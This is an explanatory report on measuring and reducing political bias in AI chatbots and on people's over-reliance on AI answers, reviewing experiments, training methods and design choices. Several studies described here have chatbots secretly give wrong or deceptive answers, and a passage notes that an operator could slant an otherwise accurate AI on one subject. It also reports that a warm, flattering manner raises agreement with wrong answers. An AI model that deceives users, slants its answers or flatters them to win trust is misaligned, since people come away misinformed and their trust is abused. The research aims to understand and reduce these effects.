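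On average, all the default answers except Grok's did better with liberals than with conservatives, though most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech. Grok's default had almost no average gap, but it did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation. It was on the Pareto frontier for only one issue in 20, because other answers usually pleased both sides more.

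The models lean to one side by default, but a simple instruction was enough to get balanced answers from them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for a paragraph from each side, its gap fell from 0.12 to 0.01.

Some issues are harder than the average penalty suggests. The penalty for a balanced answer was 26% among people on the conservative side of abortion, and 14% among people on the liberal side of moving police funding to social services. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". People who feel that way object to including the other side at all, so choosing different arguments will not satisfy them.

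The experiment also can't show that people would choose a balanced chatbot over one that agrees with them. Each participant saw only one answer per issue, so nobody compared the two. Even a loss of 8% on a rating scale could lead users to switch if they felt that slight preference every day.

### How consistency training works

A request for two paragraphs is easy to follow, but it doesn't suit every question, and a model can slant an answer without leaving anything out. Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques for doing this, such as writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. In their main example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements. Someone who saw only one of these responses might find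 it reasonable.

They measure sentiment consistency, which is whether the model uses similar rhetoric and framing for both subjects in a pair, and helpfulness consistency, which is whether it gives both a direct and substantial answer. A model that hedges everything can score well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks for can do the reverse.

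Their training method targets both:

1. **Choose topics.** They start with about 1,000 entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A model picks out roughly 500 that divide the American left and right.
2. **Write the prompts.** In 500 prompts, a user asks how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is. Another 500 just say "Tell me about" a topic.
3. **Mark the ends of the scale.** For each "Tell me about" prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant.
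4. **Score the answers.** The model in training answers the prompts, and Gemini judges the results. It scores answers to the "how good or how bad" prompts for helpfulness alone. It places answers to the "Tell me about" prompts on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing example) to 5 (like the right-wing one), and also rates how much substance they contain.
5. **Adjust the model.** Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

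The fourth step guards against balanced answers that lack substance. On the "Tell me about" prompts, the reward is the product of two scores. The first is 4 for an answer in the middle of the scale, 2 for a slight slant and 1 for a strong one. The second is 3 for an answer with real substance, 1 for a noncommittal one and 0 for one that is broken or useless.

| | Useless | Fence-sitting | Substantial |
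|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the researchers had added the numbers instead of multiplying them, a balanced answer with no content would have earned 4 points, the same as a substantial answer with a strong slant. Multiplying gives the empty answer zero points. It also gives a useful answer with a slight slant a higher score than a perfectly balanced one that avoids the question, which seems right.

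Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and tested it on 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the leading models, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On Anthropic's paired requests, whose wording differs substantially from the training prompts, the trained model's score rose from 82% to 98%.

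A system prompt was much less effective. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness raised its sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. The model became more balanced largely by becoming more guarded, a failure that multiplying the rewards prevents.

The method's main weakness is its definition of the middle. Phan and colleagues point out that if the two slanted examples are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. They had another model check whether each example leaned the requested way and whether the two were clearly different. Gemini's examples were usable 97.6% of the time and GPT-5.5's only 44.6%. But a pair can pass this check even if one example is further from a fair account than the other.

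The pairs in the test raise a similar problem. Obama and Reagan are reasonable counterparts, but systemic racism and rugged individualism are also paired, and they are not counterparts because the first is a claim about how society works and the second is an ideal. A careful writer would treat them differently, and the measure could count that as bias.

### When one side is right

Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting many viewpoints can lead to false balance, which makes a weak claim look as well supported as a strong one. Phan and colleagues include false balance among their 38 techniques of hidden bias, and some participants in Stray and colleagues' study complained of it in the balanced answers. Avoiding it requires knowing what kind of question the user has asked.

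"Did average rents rise after the cap?" is a factual question. If the data are good, a model should report what happened, and adding a paragraph for people who believe otherwise would mislead. "Should the security of today's tenants matter more than the chances of people still looking for a flat?" is a question of values, so a model should give the best case for each side. "Is rent control working?" is both, because the answer depends on what happened to rents and on what the policy is supposed to achieve. A model should treat the two parts separately, first reporting the evidence with as much confidence as it deserves, then explaining how people who accept the same figures can still reach different conclusions.

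Stray and colleagues argue that most real controversies mix questions of fact and value. They suspect that even apparent disagreements about facts are usually about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. That may be right, but one side of a dispute about sources can still have the better case. For example, the level of rents is still a question of fact even if someone distrusts the statistics office.

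All the measures could penalise an answer that is true but one-sided, though in different circumstances.

OpenAI's test counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so a plain statement that the climate is warming should pass. An answer that gave only facts in favour of rent control would rightly lose marks, even if they were all true. But a grader model has to classify which viewpoints are legitimate, and this classification may affect the score more than anything else.

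Anthropic's test checks whether a model gives similarly strong evidence on both sides. Suppose one user asks for evidence that a policy worked, another asks for evidence that it failed, and nearly all the good studies found that it worked. An honest model would give the first user more evidence than the second, and a strict grader would mark it down for that. Most of the test's requests probably don't create this problem, since a model can help equally with persuasive essays or jokes whatever the facts are. But some ask the model to evaluate evidence or say what research supports a position.

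Consistency training rewards the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing account, which isn't where the truth lies when the evidence favours one of them. Phan and colleagues say the method affects only the points contested between the two framings and leaves consensus positions alone. That would follow if both slanted examples stated the consensus correctly and differed only in tone, but one technique for slanting an answer is to leave out inconvenient facts.

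**Equal approval** is the most exposed to falsehood because it takes no account of truth. An accurate answer approved by 75% of one side and 45% of the other loses to a vague answer approved by 60% of each. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth, and their study covered only questions of values. They expect that people would reject misleading arguments from the opposing side, which would push the winning answer towards the facts, but they leave testing this to future research. This seems likely to work when the deceived side's opponents know the subject well, but it can't correct a falsehood that both sides believe.

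To decide which views deserve a place, Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number of positions and guaranteeing one to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up a large enough share of the population. With four positions, that share would be a quarter. The rule is attractive for questions of value because it keeps the developer from deciding which moral views are respectable, but it is a mistake for questions of fact because a false belief doesn't become better supported when more people hold it.

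Stray and colleagues reply that suppressing a dangerous idea that many people hold is probably unwise, and that factions excluded from democratic debate tend to turn against democracy. But an answer can address a widespread false belief seriously without giving it equal standing, by explaining who holds it and why it seems plausible, then stating that the evidence is against it.

A developer could reduce the conflict by scoring accuracy first, rejecting answers with false claims or important omissions, and scoring only the rest on balance. This wouldn't settle disputes about what the evidence shows, but it would stop a model from winning approval with a false claim. The developer would also have to measure accuracy and balance separately, and a model that leads on one may not lead on the other. In the NewsBench test, GPT-5.5 made the fewest false claims, but its answers were neutral less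 often than Claude's and Gemini's.

### Other languages and other countries

People in many countries use the same few models, but most tests of balance are in English and about American politics. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages. In each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral on each of 14 topics.

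The researchers turned the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each model, language and topic, they then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's arguments for from its arguments against, and used it to place the neutral passages between the two. If a model's "neutral" writing on AI regulation is close to its case for regulation in one language and close to its case against in another, the position it presents as neutral changes with the language.

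The lean of the answers varied more between languages than between models. Of the variation that followed a pattern, 62% was related to language, 26% to topic alone and 12% to the choice of model. No language's answers leaned the same way on every topic. Answers in Thai and English might differ on one subject and agree on the next, so a developer can't fix the problem with a single correction for each language. The models also shared much of the pattern, so switching from an American model to a French or Chinese one wouldn't avoid it.

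These percentages describe only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was between the ten prompts for the same model, language and topic, mostly because the researchers worded the requests differently. Language therefore accounts for about 7% of all the variation, and rewording a question will often change the slant of the answer more than translating it. Some of the language effect may come from the particular translations. To check this, the researchers compared prompts that used near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing this one word moved the neutral point by 0.16 units on their scale, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

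Amayuelas and colleagues also had a model grade pairs of passages for even-handedness, using a procedure like Anthropic's. The model found unequal treatment in 14.5% of pairs. All 11 models tested did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60–75% of pairs were even-handed. When one side got more help, it was the side in favour 11.5 times as often as the side against. On these three topics, the side in favour supported gender policies, migration or environmental policies, so the result fits the liberal lean in Stray and colleagues' study. Part of the gap on climate policy may reflect the evidence rather than bias, and the grades can't separate the two.

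Language is an imperfect stand-in for country. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City have different political parties and disputes, but a test that varies only the language does not distinguish between them. Balance depends on the country, because a position that is mainstream in one may be fringe in another. An answer on healthcare that gives equal space to the US Democratic and Republican positions could leave out the main disagreement in another country.

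OpenAI says early results suggest that the five faults it measures are consistent across regions. That is plausible for faults like dismissing the user, but a grader can't recognise one-sided coverage without knowing what the local sides are. Equal approval adapts more easily to other countries, because it needs only a survey of where people stand on an issue and what they think of the answers. It also doesn't assume a left and a right, which is useful even in the United States, where Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide. But someone would have to run the survey in each country, and Stray and colleagues have so far run it in only one.

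### Can models grade other models for balance?

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgement of what is balanced. The exceptions are the human survey and the comparison of neutral passages across languages, which used a simple classifier. Model graders tend to be more consistent than human ones. When Anthropic compared graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%.

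Two graders can agree and still both be wrong, because developers train their models on much of the same text and most leading models lean the same way by default. If both graders treat a liberal framing as the ordinary way to describe an issue, they will both rate it as neutral.

Graders can also agree on a ranking while disagreeing about how much bias there is. Amayuelas and colleagues tried three graders from different companies on the same pairs. The strictest rated 85.9% of them even-handed and the most lenient 97.2%, although all three identified the same problem topics and the same direction of bias. A developer could therefore raise its published score by several points by changing the grader. Graders can interpret the definition of even-handedness differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude puts more weight than GPT-5 on whether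 the two answers match in substance and presentation.

Phan and colleagues sensibly trained with one judge, Gemini, and tested with another, GPT-5.5. Their trained model had the highest average score under all four judges they tried. But its sentiment consistency was 61.5% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 45.2% with DeepSeek, and the order of the leading models also changed between judges. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each ranked themselves first among the six leading models in that comparison, GPT-5.5 by only 0.2 points, while Gemini and Claude did not. These self-rankings are too inconsistent to show that models favour themselves, but the differences between judges are a good reason not to rely on just one.

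Human ratings avoid this problem but are slow and expensive. Stray and colleagues needed thousands of people to test 1,600 answers, and developers release new models every few weeks. The researchers suggest rating new answers automatically with simulated survey respondents that have been checked against the real ones. The simulated respondents would also be language models, so someone would have to keep checking them against real people as models and opinions change.

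## Do people rely on AI answers more than they should?

Even a carefully trained model will sometimes be wrong, and the harm then depends on whether people believe it. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI answer when checking or one's own judgement would have done better. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, means rejecting a right one. Researchers often measure them as two rates:

- over-reliance rate = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers
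- under-reliance rate = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers

### How someone can accept most wrong answers and still gain

Suppose someone asks an AI 1,000 questions and it gets 900 right. Without the AI, this person would get 60% right, and for simplicity we assume that rate is the same for the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The person accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and uses their own answer for the rest.

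| | AI right (900 questions) | AI wrong (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the AI's answer | 855, all right | 80, all wrong |
| User answers alone | 45, of which 27 right | 20, of which 12 right |

The user ends with 855 + 27 + 12 = 894 right answers, compared with 600 when working alone. The over-reliance rate of 80% is high, but it applies to only 100 questions.

More generally, let the AI be right with probability *a* and the user alone with probability *h*, and let the user accept a share *r* of the AI's right answers and *w* of its wrong ones. The gain from using the AI is then

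*a* × *r* × (1 − *h*) − (1 − *a*) × *w* × *h*

The first part counts questions that the user gets right only because of the AI, and the second counts questions that the user gets wrong only because of it. Here the gain is 0.342 − 0.048 = 0.294, or 294 extra right answers per 1,000 questions. At these acceptance rates, the user would do better alone only if the AI were right less than about 56% of the time.

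The user would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, which gives a total of 900 right. Rejecting 20 wrong answers gained 12 right ones, but rejecting 45 right answers lost 18. Being more suspicious of every answer can therefore lower the total. If the user halved the over-reliance rate to 40% but rejected 15% of the right answers, the total would fall to 882. Halving it without rejecting any more right answers would raise the total to 918. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, accordingly uses a definition based on people's "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act on the difference.

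The 80 accepted errors still matter, because the user would have answered 48 of those questions correctly without the AI. The total also gives every error the same weight, though one wrong drug dose can matter more than hundreds of right answers about films. And people who ask the same AI may all make the same mistake, whereas people who work alone tend to make different ones, which friends or colleagues may correct.

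### What people do with planted errors

To measure over-reliance, researchers need many wrong answers, so they usually make the AI give some on purpose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

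In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

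Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without really examining it. They see AI as a new mode of thought, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) says it is now as influential as intuition and deliberation. The experiments support a more modest claim. The planted errors were the answers people tend to reach by themselves, so some of the 79.8% would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. The results also can't show how much anyone thought, because a person may read the AI's explanation carefully and still find it convincing.

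Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and their results support this. People with access to the AI solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, more than people without it, even though the AI was wrong half the time. On these figures, the AI would have had to be wrong on almost two-thirds of the puzzles before access did more harm than good.

In one of the other two experiments, a 30-second limit made people less accurate with or without the AI, but they followed its wrong answers about as often as before. In the other, people were paid for right answers and told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20%, and also followed slightly more of the right ones. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no AI. The feedback may have helped,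 but chatbot users at home rarely learn straight away which answers were wrong.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted right and wrong answers but not abstentions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied abstentions in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

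In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a search summary does (35% without the AI, 1% with it). In the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants who were not offered money for right answers got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as being used where people would have declined to answer. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

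Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. This is the penalty rule for training models, with a threshold of 50%, applied to people. In the first experiment with these payments, people with the AI still abstained only 2% of the time, and their answers imply an average loss of about six cents a question, compared with about one cent for people without it. Later experiments reminded people of the payments before every question, and abstentions with the AI rose to 7–8%, still far below the roughly 40% without it.

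Under that rule, someone who is 74% sure should answer, and people who had both the AI and the payments were 74% sure on average. They acted sensibly given their confidence, but it was far too high. It isn't clear that they should have known better, because nobody warned them that the AI was poor at this kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that they haven't tested an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, it would often be good if fewer people said "I don't know."

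### When the AI has earned people's trust

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a reliable AI becomes unreliable. They gave 917 people three rounds of questions about short news and history videos, on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant running on Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

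People often skipped the part of the video that held the answer. Among those who did, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points compared with having no AI, while the deceptive assistant lowered it by 29 to 32 points, to around 20%. Among people who had watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Participants chose whether to watch, so some of this difference may exist because more careful people watched more.

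People's average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no AI, a helpful AI or a deceptive one. But some people noticed a problem. With the short videos, the share of answers for which people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part rose from 7.9% to 15.7% when the assistant became deceptive.

People had used the assistant more each round while it was helpful, and it saved them time, about 25% on the longer videos. After the first two rounds, it was reasonable to trust it in the third. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of sudden failure or deliberate manipulation than about poor judgment by users. An operator could exploit the same trust by keeping an AI accurate on most subjects and slanting it on one.

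### Does being able to check solve the problem?

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions. Each page showed a chatbot's answer, with links, and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Like real users, participants could consult any other source, including other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

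Eighty-two participants checked the chatbot's answers by opening ordinary web pages for every question, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and one wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it". There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. They also rejected answers to questions they thought were hard for a chatbot, so they avoided some wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

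Opening more web pages didn't make people more accurate, but the questions were unusually hard to check, and checking should work better when the truth is easy to find. One question was which non-primate animals were first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a later study of elephants became more famous, and many websites call it the first. Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answers in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answers, so anyone who searched was quite likely to find a page with the same mistake.

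People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate overall. But each person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more of these sources than usual, so the advantage may come from other differences between people rather than from the sources.

The experiment also tested the effect of warmth. For half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to "dive in" further, but the content of its answers was the same as the neutral chatbot's. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would agree with the warm one about two times in three. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided what to trust.

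Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. Warmth also had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one. The result deserves a larger follow-up, especially since developers have commercial reasons to make chatbots friendly.

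### How often do people open the sources?

In ordinary use, people rarely open the links an AI provides. The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked a link inside it 1% of the time. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened came from the chatbot's links.

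A much smaller study found more clicking. For a search-marketing newsletter, Kevin Indig and colleagues recorded the screens of 69 Americans doing assigned searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, participants clicked links inside AI Overviews 7.4% of the time on desktop computers and 19% on phones. They knew they were being recorded, which may explain some of the difference.

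However, clicks on these links are an incomplete measure of checking. In 38% of sessions with an overview, people in the same study opened a second source, often on Reddit or YouTube, to verify what they had read. They also read further down on subjects like health and money. Some clicks may not be checks, since people also follow links to buy things or read more. Still, the low click rates show that a citation beside a claim rarely leads a reader to test that claim.

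CNTI interviewed 53 regular chatbot users for *Chatbots for News* (2026). Most used chatbots alongside other sources, not in place of them. They made an effort to verify an answer only if it contradicted what they already thought or if a mistake would have serious consequences. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things that didn't matter much.

It makes sense to check AI answers when the stakes are high, but checking only the surprising ones is riskier because false answers that fit the user's beliefs go unchecked. Someone who is sure that rent control fails might look up a chatbot's claim that it worked in one city but accept an invented study showing that it failed in another.

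Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, but they corrected it and kept using it. They were less patient with the news media. The errors they caught were often on subjects they already knew well. For example, a chatbot gave one interviewee last year's college football schedule. People are likely to catch fewer errors on unfamiliar subjects, where they need the most help.

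When CNTI's interviewees did check an answer, they most often compared two chatbots. This catches errors that only one of them makes, but models trained on much of the same text can easily share a mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied question-answering teams with AI helpers and found that teams abandoned a correct answer much more often when the AIs agreed on a wrong one.

### Evidence that people manage well

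Those teams still relied on AI quite well overall. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct AI help, and the AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The second figure uses a stricter definition of over-reliance than the share of wrong answers accepted, because it counts only cases where people gave up a right answer because of the AI. It also produces much smaller numbers. The user in the worked example, who accepted 80% of wrong answers, would score 8% (48 of the 600 questions they would have got right alone).

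In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and made no significant difference on those it had answered incorrectly. The paper calls this asymmetry a sign of over-reliance. But it is hard to describe as harm, because people's accuracy did not measurably fall when the AI was wrong.

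The most important contrary evidence comes from a British trial in which the researchers planted no errors in the chatbots' answers. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,147 people how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

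Researching a topic with a chatbot or a search engine made people believe true statements more and false ones less. On a seven-point scale, the gap between belief in true and false statements grew by about 0.26 points more for topics people had researched than for topics they hadn't. This effect was 0.02 points larger with chatbots than with search. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, and search users took about 20. In follow-up experiments with another 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version left people worse informed than the ordinary one.

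The trial does not quite prove that chatbots and search are equally good. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 points as negligible, but the plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Even at the end of that range least favourable to chatbots, chatbot users would have kept about two-thirds of the benefit of researching, which rules out the idea that chatbots left these people badly misinformed.

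Search is also a fairer comparison than unaided judgement, because people with a question usually look it up somewhere, and search misleads people too. Yazan and colleagues cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Møller and colleagues cite an American study by Taylor and Richey (2024) that also found similar gains in political knowledge from ChatGPT and Google.

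The British result comes only from short sessions on four much-discussed issues, and the researchers left out models already known for strong bias. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though most are at the UK government's AI Security Institute. An average over many statements could also hide a few serious errors. Luettgau and colleagues didn't measure how often people accepted wrong answers, so their participants may have been just as trusting as Shaw and Nave's. They would still have learned as much as they did if the chatbots were mostly right.

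### How well do planted errors predict ordinary use?

Planted-error experiments measure what people do when an AI is wrong, but not how often people get wrong answers from AI. The AI was wrong half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiment and almost always in Marcoccia and colleagues', while the best chatbots got about 95% of Stanford HAI's multiple-choice news questions right. If people treated an AI that was right 90% of the time the same way they treated Shaw and Nave's, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without AI.

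People probably wouldn't treat a very accurate chatbot exactly as participants treated the assistants in the experiments. People in the video experiment used the assistant more as it proved helpful, and users of a very accurate chatbot may eventually stop looking for errors. Their over-reliance rate could then be higher than in the experiments, even if the total harm was lower.

Planted errors are also becoming less like the errors people encounter. Yazan and colleagues hoped to use questions from a public collection that chatbots had answered wrongly, but current models could answer most of them, so they kept one and wrote the other five themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest of their film questions correctly. A real error from a good model is more likely to concern something obscure or disputed,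 which users will find harder to catch.

The experiments also test only false statements, so the over-reliance rate excludes harm from missing information. Google's health overviews lost accuracy mostly because they omitted content, and readers cannot reject an omitted warning as they could a false statement.

Motivation differs too. Most participants were online workers answering questions they hadn't chosen, for a few pence or cents each. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine has far more reason to check. But people usually ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they have less knowledge to check the AI's answer against.

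Whether someone relies on an AI too much depends on whether checking its answers is worth the time. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a five-minute check catches half of its errors. Catching one error then takes 100 minutes of checking on average. That is worth it for drug doses but not for the colour of a football kit, so most of the answers people leave unchecked are probably not worth checking. The stronger evidence of over-reliance is that people choose poorly which answers to check. Yazan and colleagues' participants checked right and wrong answers equally often, and many of CNTI's interviewees accepted an answer because it felt right.

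## Which designs help people rely on AI answers the right amount?

If people choose poorly which AI answers to check, a good design should help them choose better. It should help them accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones, since being warier of every answer can leave people with fewer right answers overall. People could use this help, since only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true, according to the Pew Research Center.

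### A warning on every answer

The easiest design to add is a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested such a notice with 400 people, as well as highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high and giving hints instead of a direct answer. Participants solved logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They then saw the AI's advice and answered again.

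These designs made people accept less bad advice, but mostly by making them accept less advice overall. Only the notice improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, and only on the logic puzzles. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding correctly.

Neither task is much like looking something up. Bo and colleagues left out factual questions because people can't reason their way to a fact they don't know. A general warning may well work worse for information seeking, because someone who rejects a chatbot's answer about a drug dose has less to fall back on than someone who rejects its answer to a puzzle.

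### Citations

In an experiment reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), references raised people's trust in AI answers even when one of the links was faulty. In early 2024, 4,927 Americans read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Adding references raised the score by 0.09 points. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference.

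The experiment shows that people rarely notice a bad link. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, and those who got a bad link there trusted that answer about as much as everyone else did. The experiment didn't test whether citations make people believe false information, because the researchers changed the links but not the text of the answers, and they measured stated trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers. The effect on stated trust was also small.

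Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, come closer to testing what matters. They gave each of 308 people eight factual questions from a set of 12, each with two possible answers. For example, one question asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and three links. The last two columns of the table show estimates of how many questions people would get right if they treated a more accurate or less accurate AI the same way.

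| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total right if AI is right 50% of the time | Total right if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Links helped people accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones. Explanations didn't, because they made wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. But explanations would still help people who use a very accurate AI, because it gives many more right answers than wrong ones.

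Links probably worked here because they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when Theta was wrong, so anyone who opened them had a fair chance of finding the mistake. Participants opened them about a quarter of the time, and 45 said they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. Another 29 said they had rejected answers without links, but that habit would not protect them from an AI that invents its links. In Google's health overviews, the linked pages did not support about 43% of the cited statements, so everyday citations probably help less than those in Kim and colleagues' study.

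A useful citation would show the supporting passage next to the claim. One of the Google answers that Li and Aral collected, about policies to fight inflation, recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Readers would be much more likely to spot the error if they saw a sentence from that article beside the advice instead of a small link icon. For a claim that rent control raised average rents, the passage should also show which city and years the finding covers. If the system can't find a supporting passage, it should mark the claim as unsupported instead of attaching the most closely related page.

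Aral and colleagues similarly recommend linking each important claim to a specific passage that the reader can reach in one click. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young Americans, who tended to prefer excerpts that opened inside the answer. One liked an excerpt because "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". But eight people's preferences don't show that excerpts would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. A quotation might reassure people who don't read it, much as a link does, and a system could quote a misleading sentence from a good page.

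### Showing doubt

A chatbot can express doubt in words, with a number or by highlighting part of an answer. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment which found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect both trust and reliance, but that the effect depends heavily on the wording.

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and some were dangerous, such as one that gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

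On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost the same amount (3.77 to 3.62). The confidence signs shifted ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, so their value depends entirely on how well they match the answers' correctness. Signs that always matched would have roughly doubled the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, while signs that were always wrong would have eliminated it. A display of doubt therefore can't be better than the model's calibration, which training can improve but which often worsens on unfamiliar questions.

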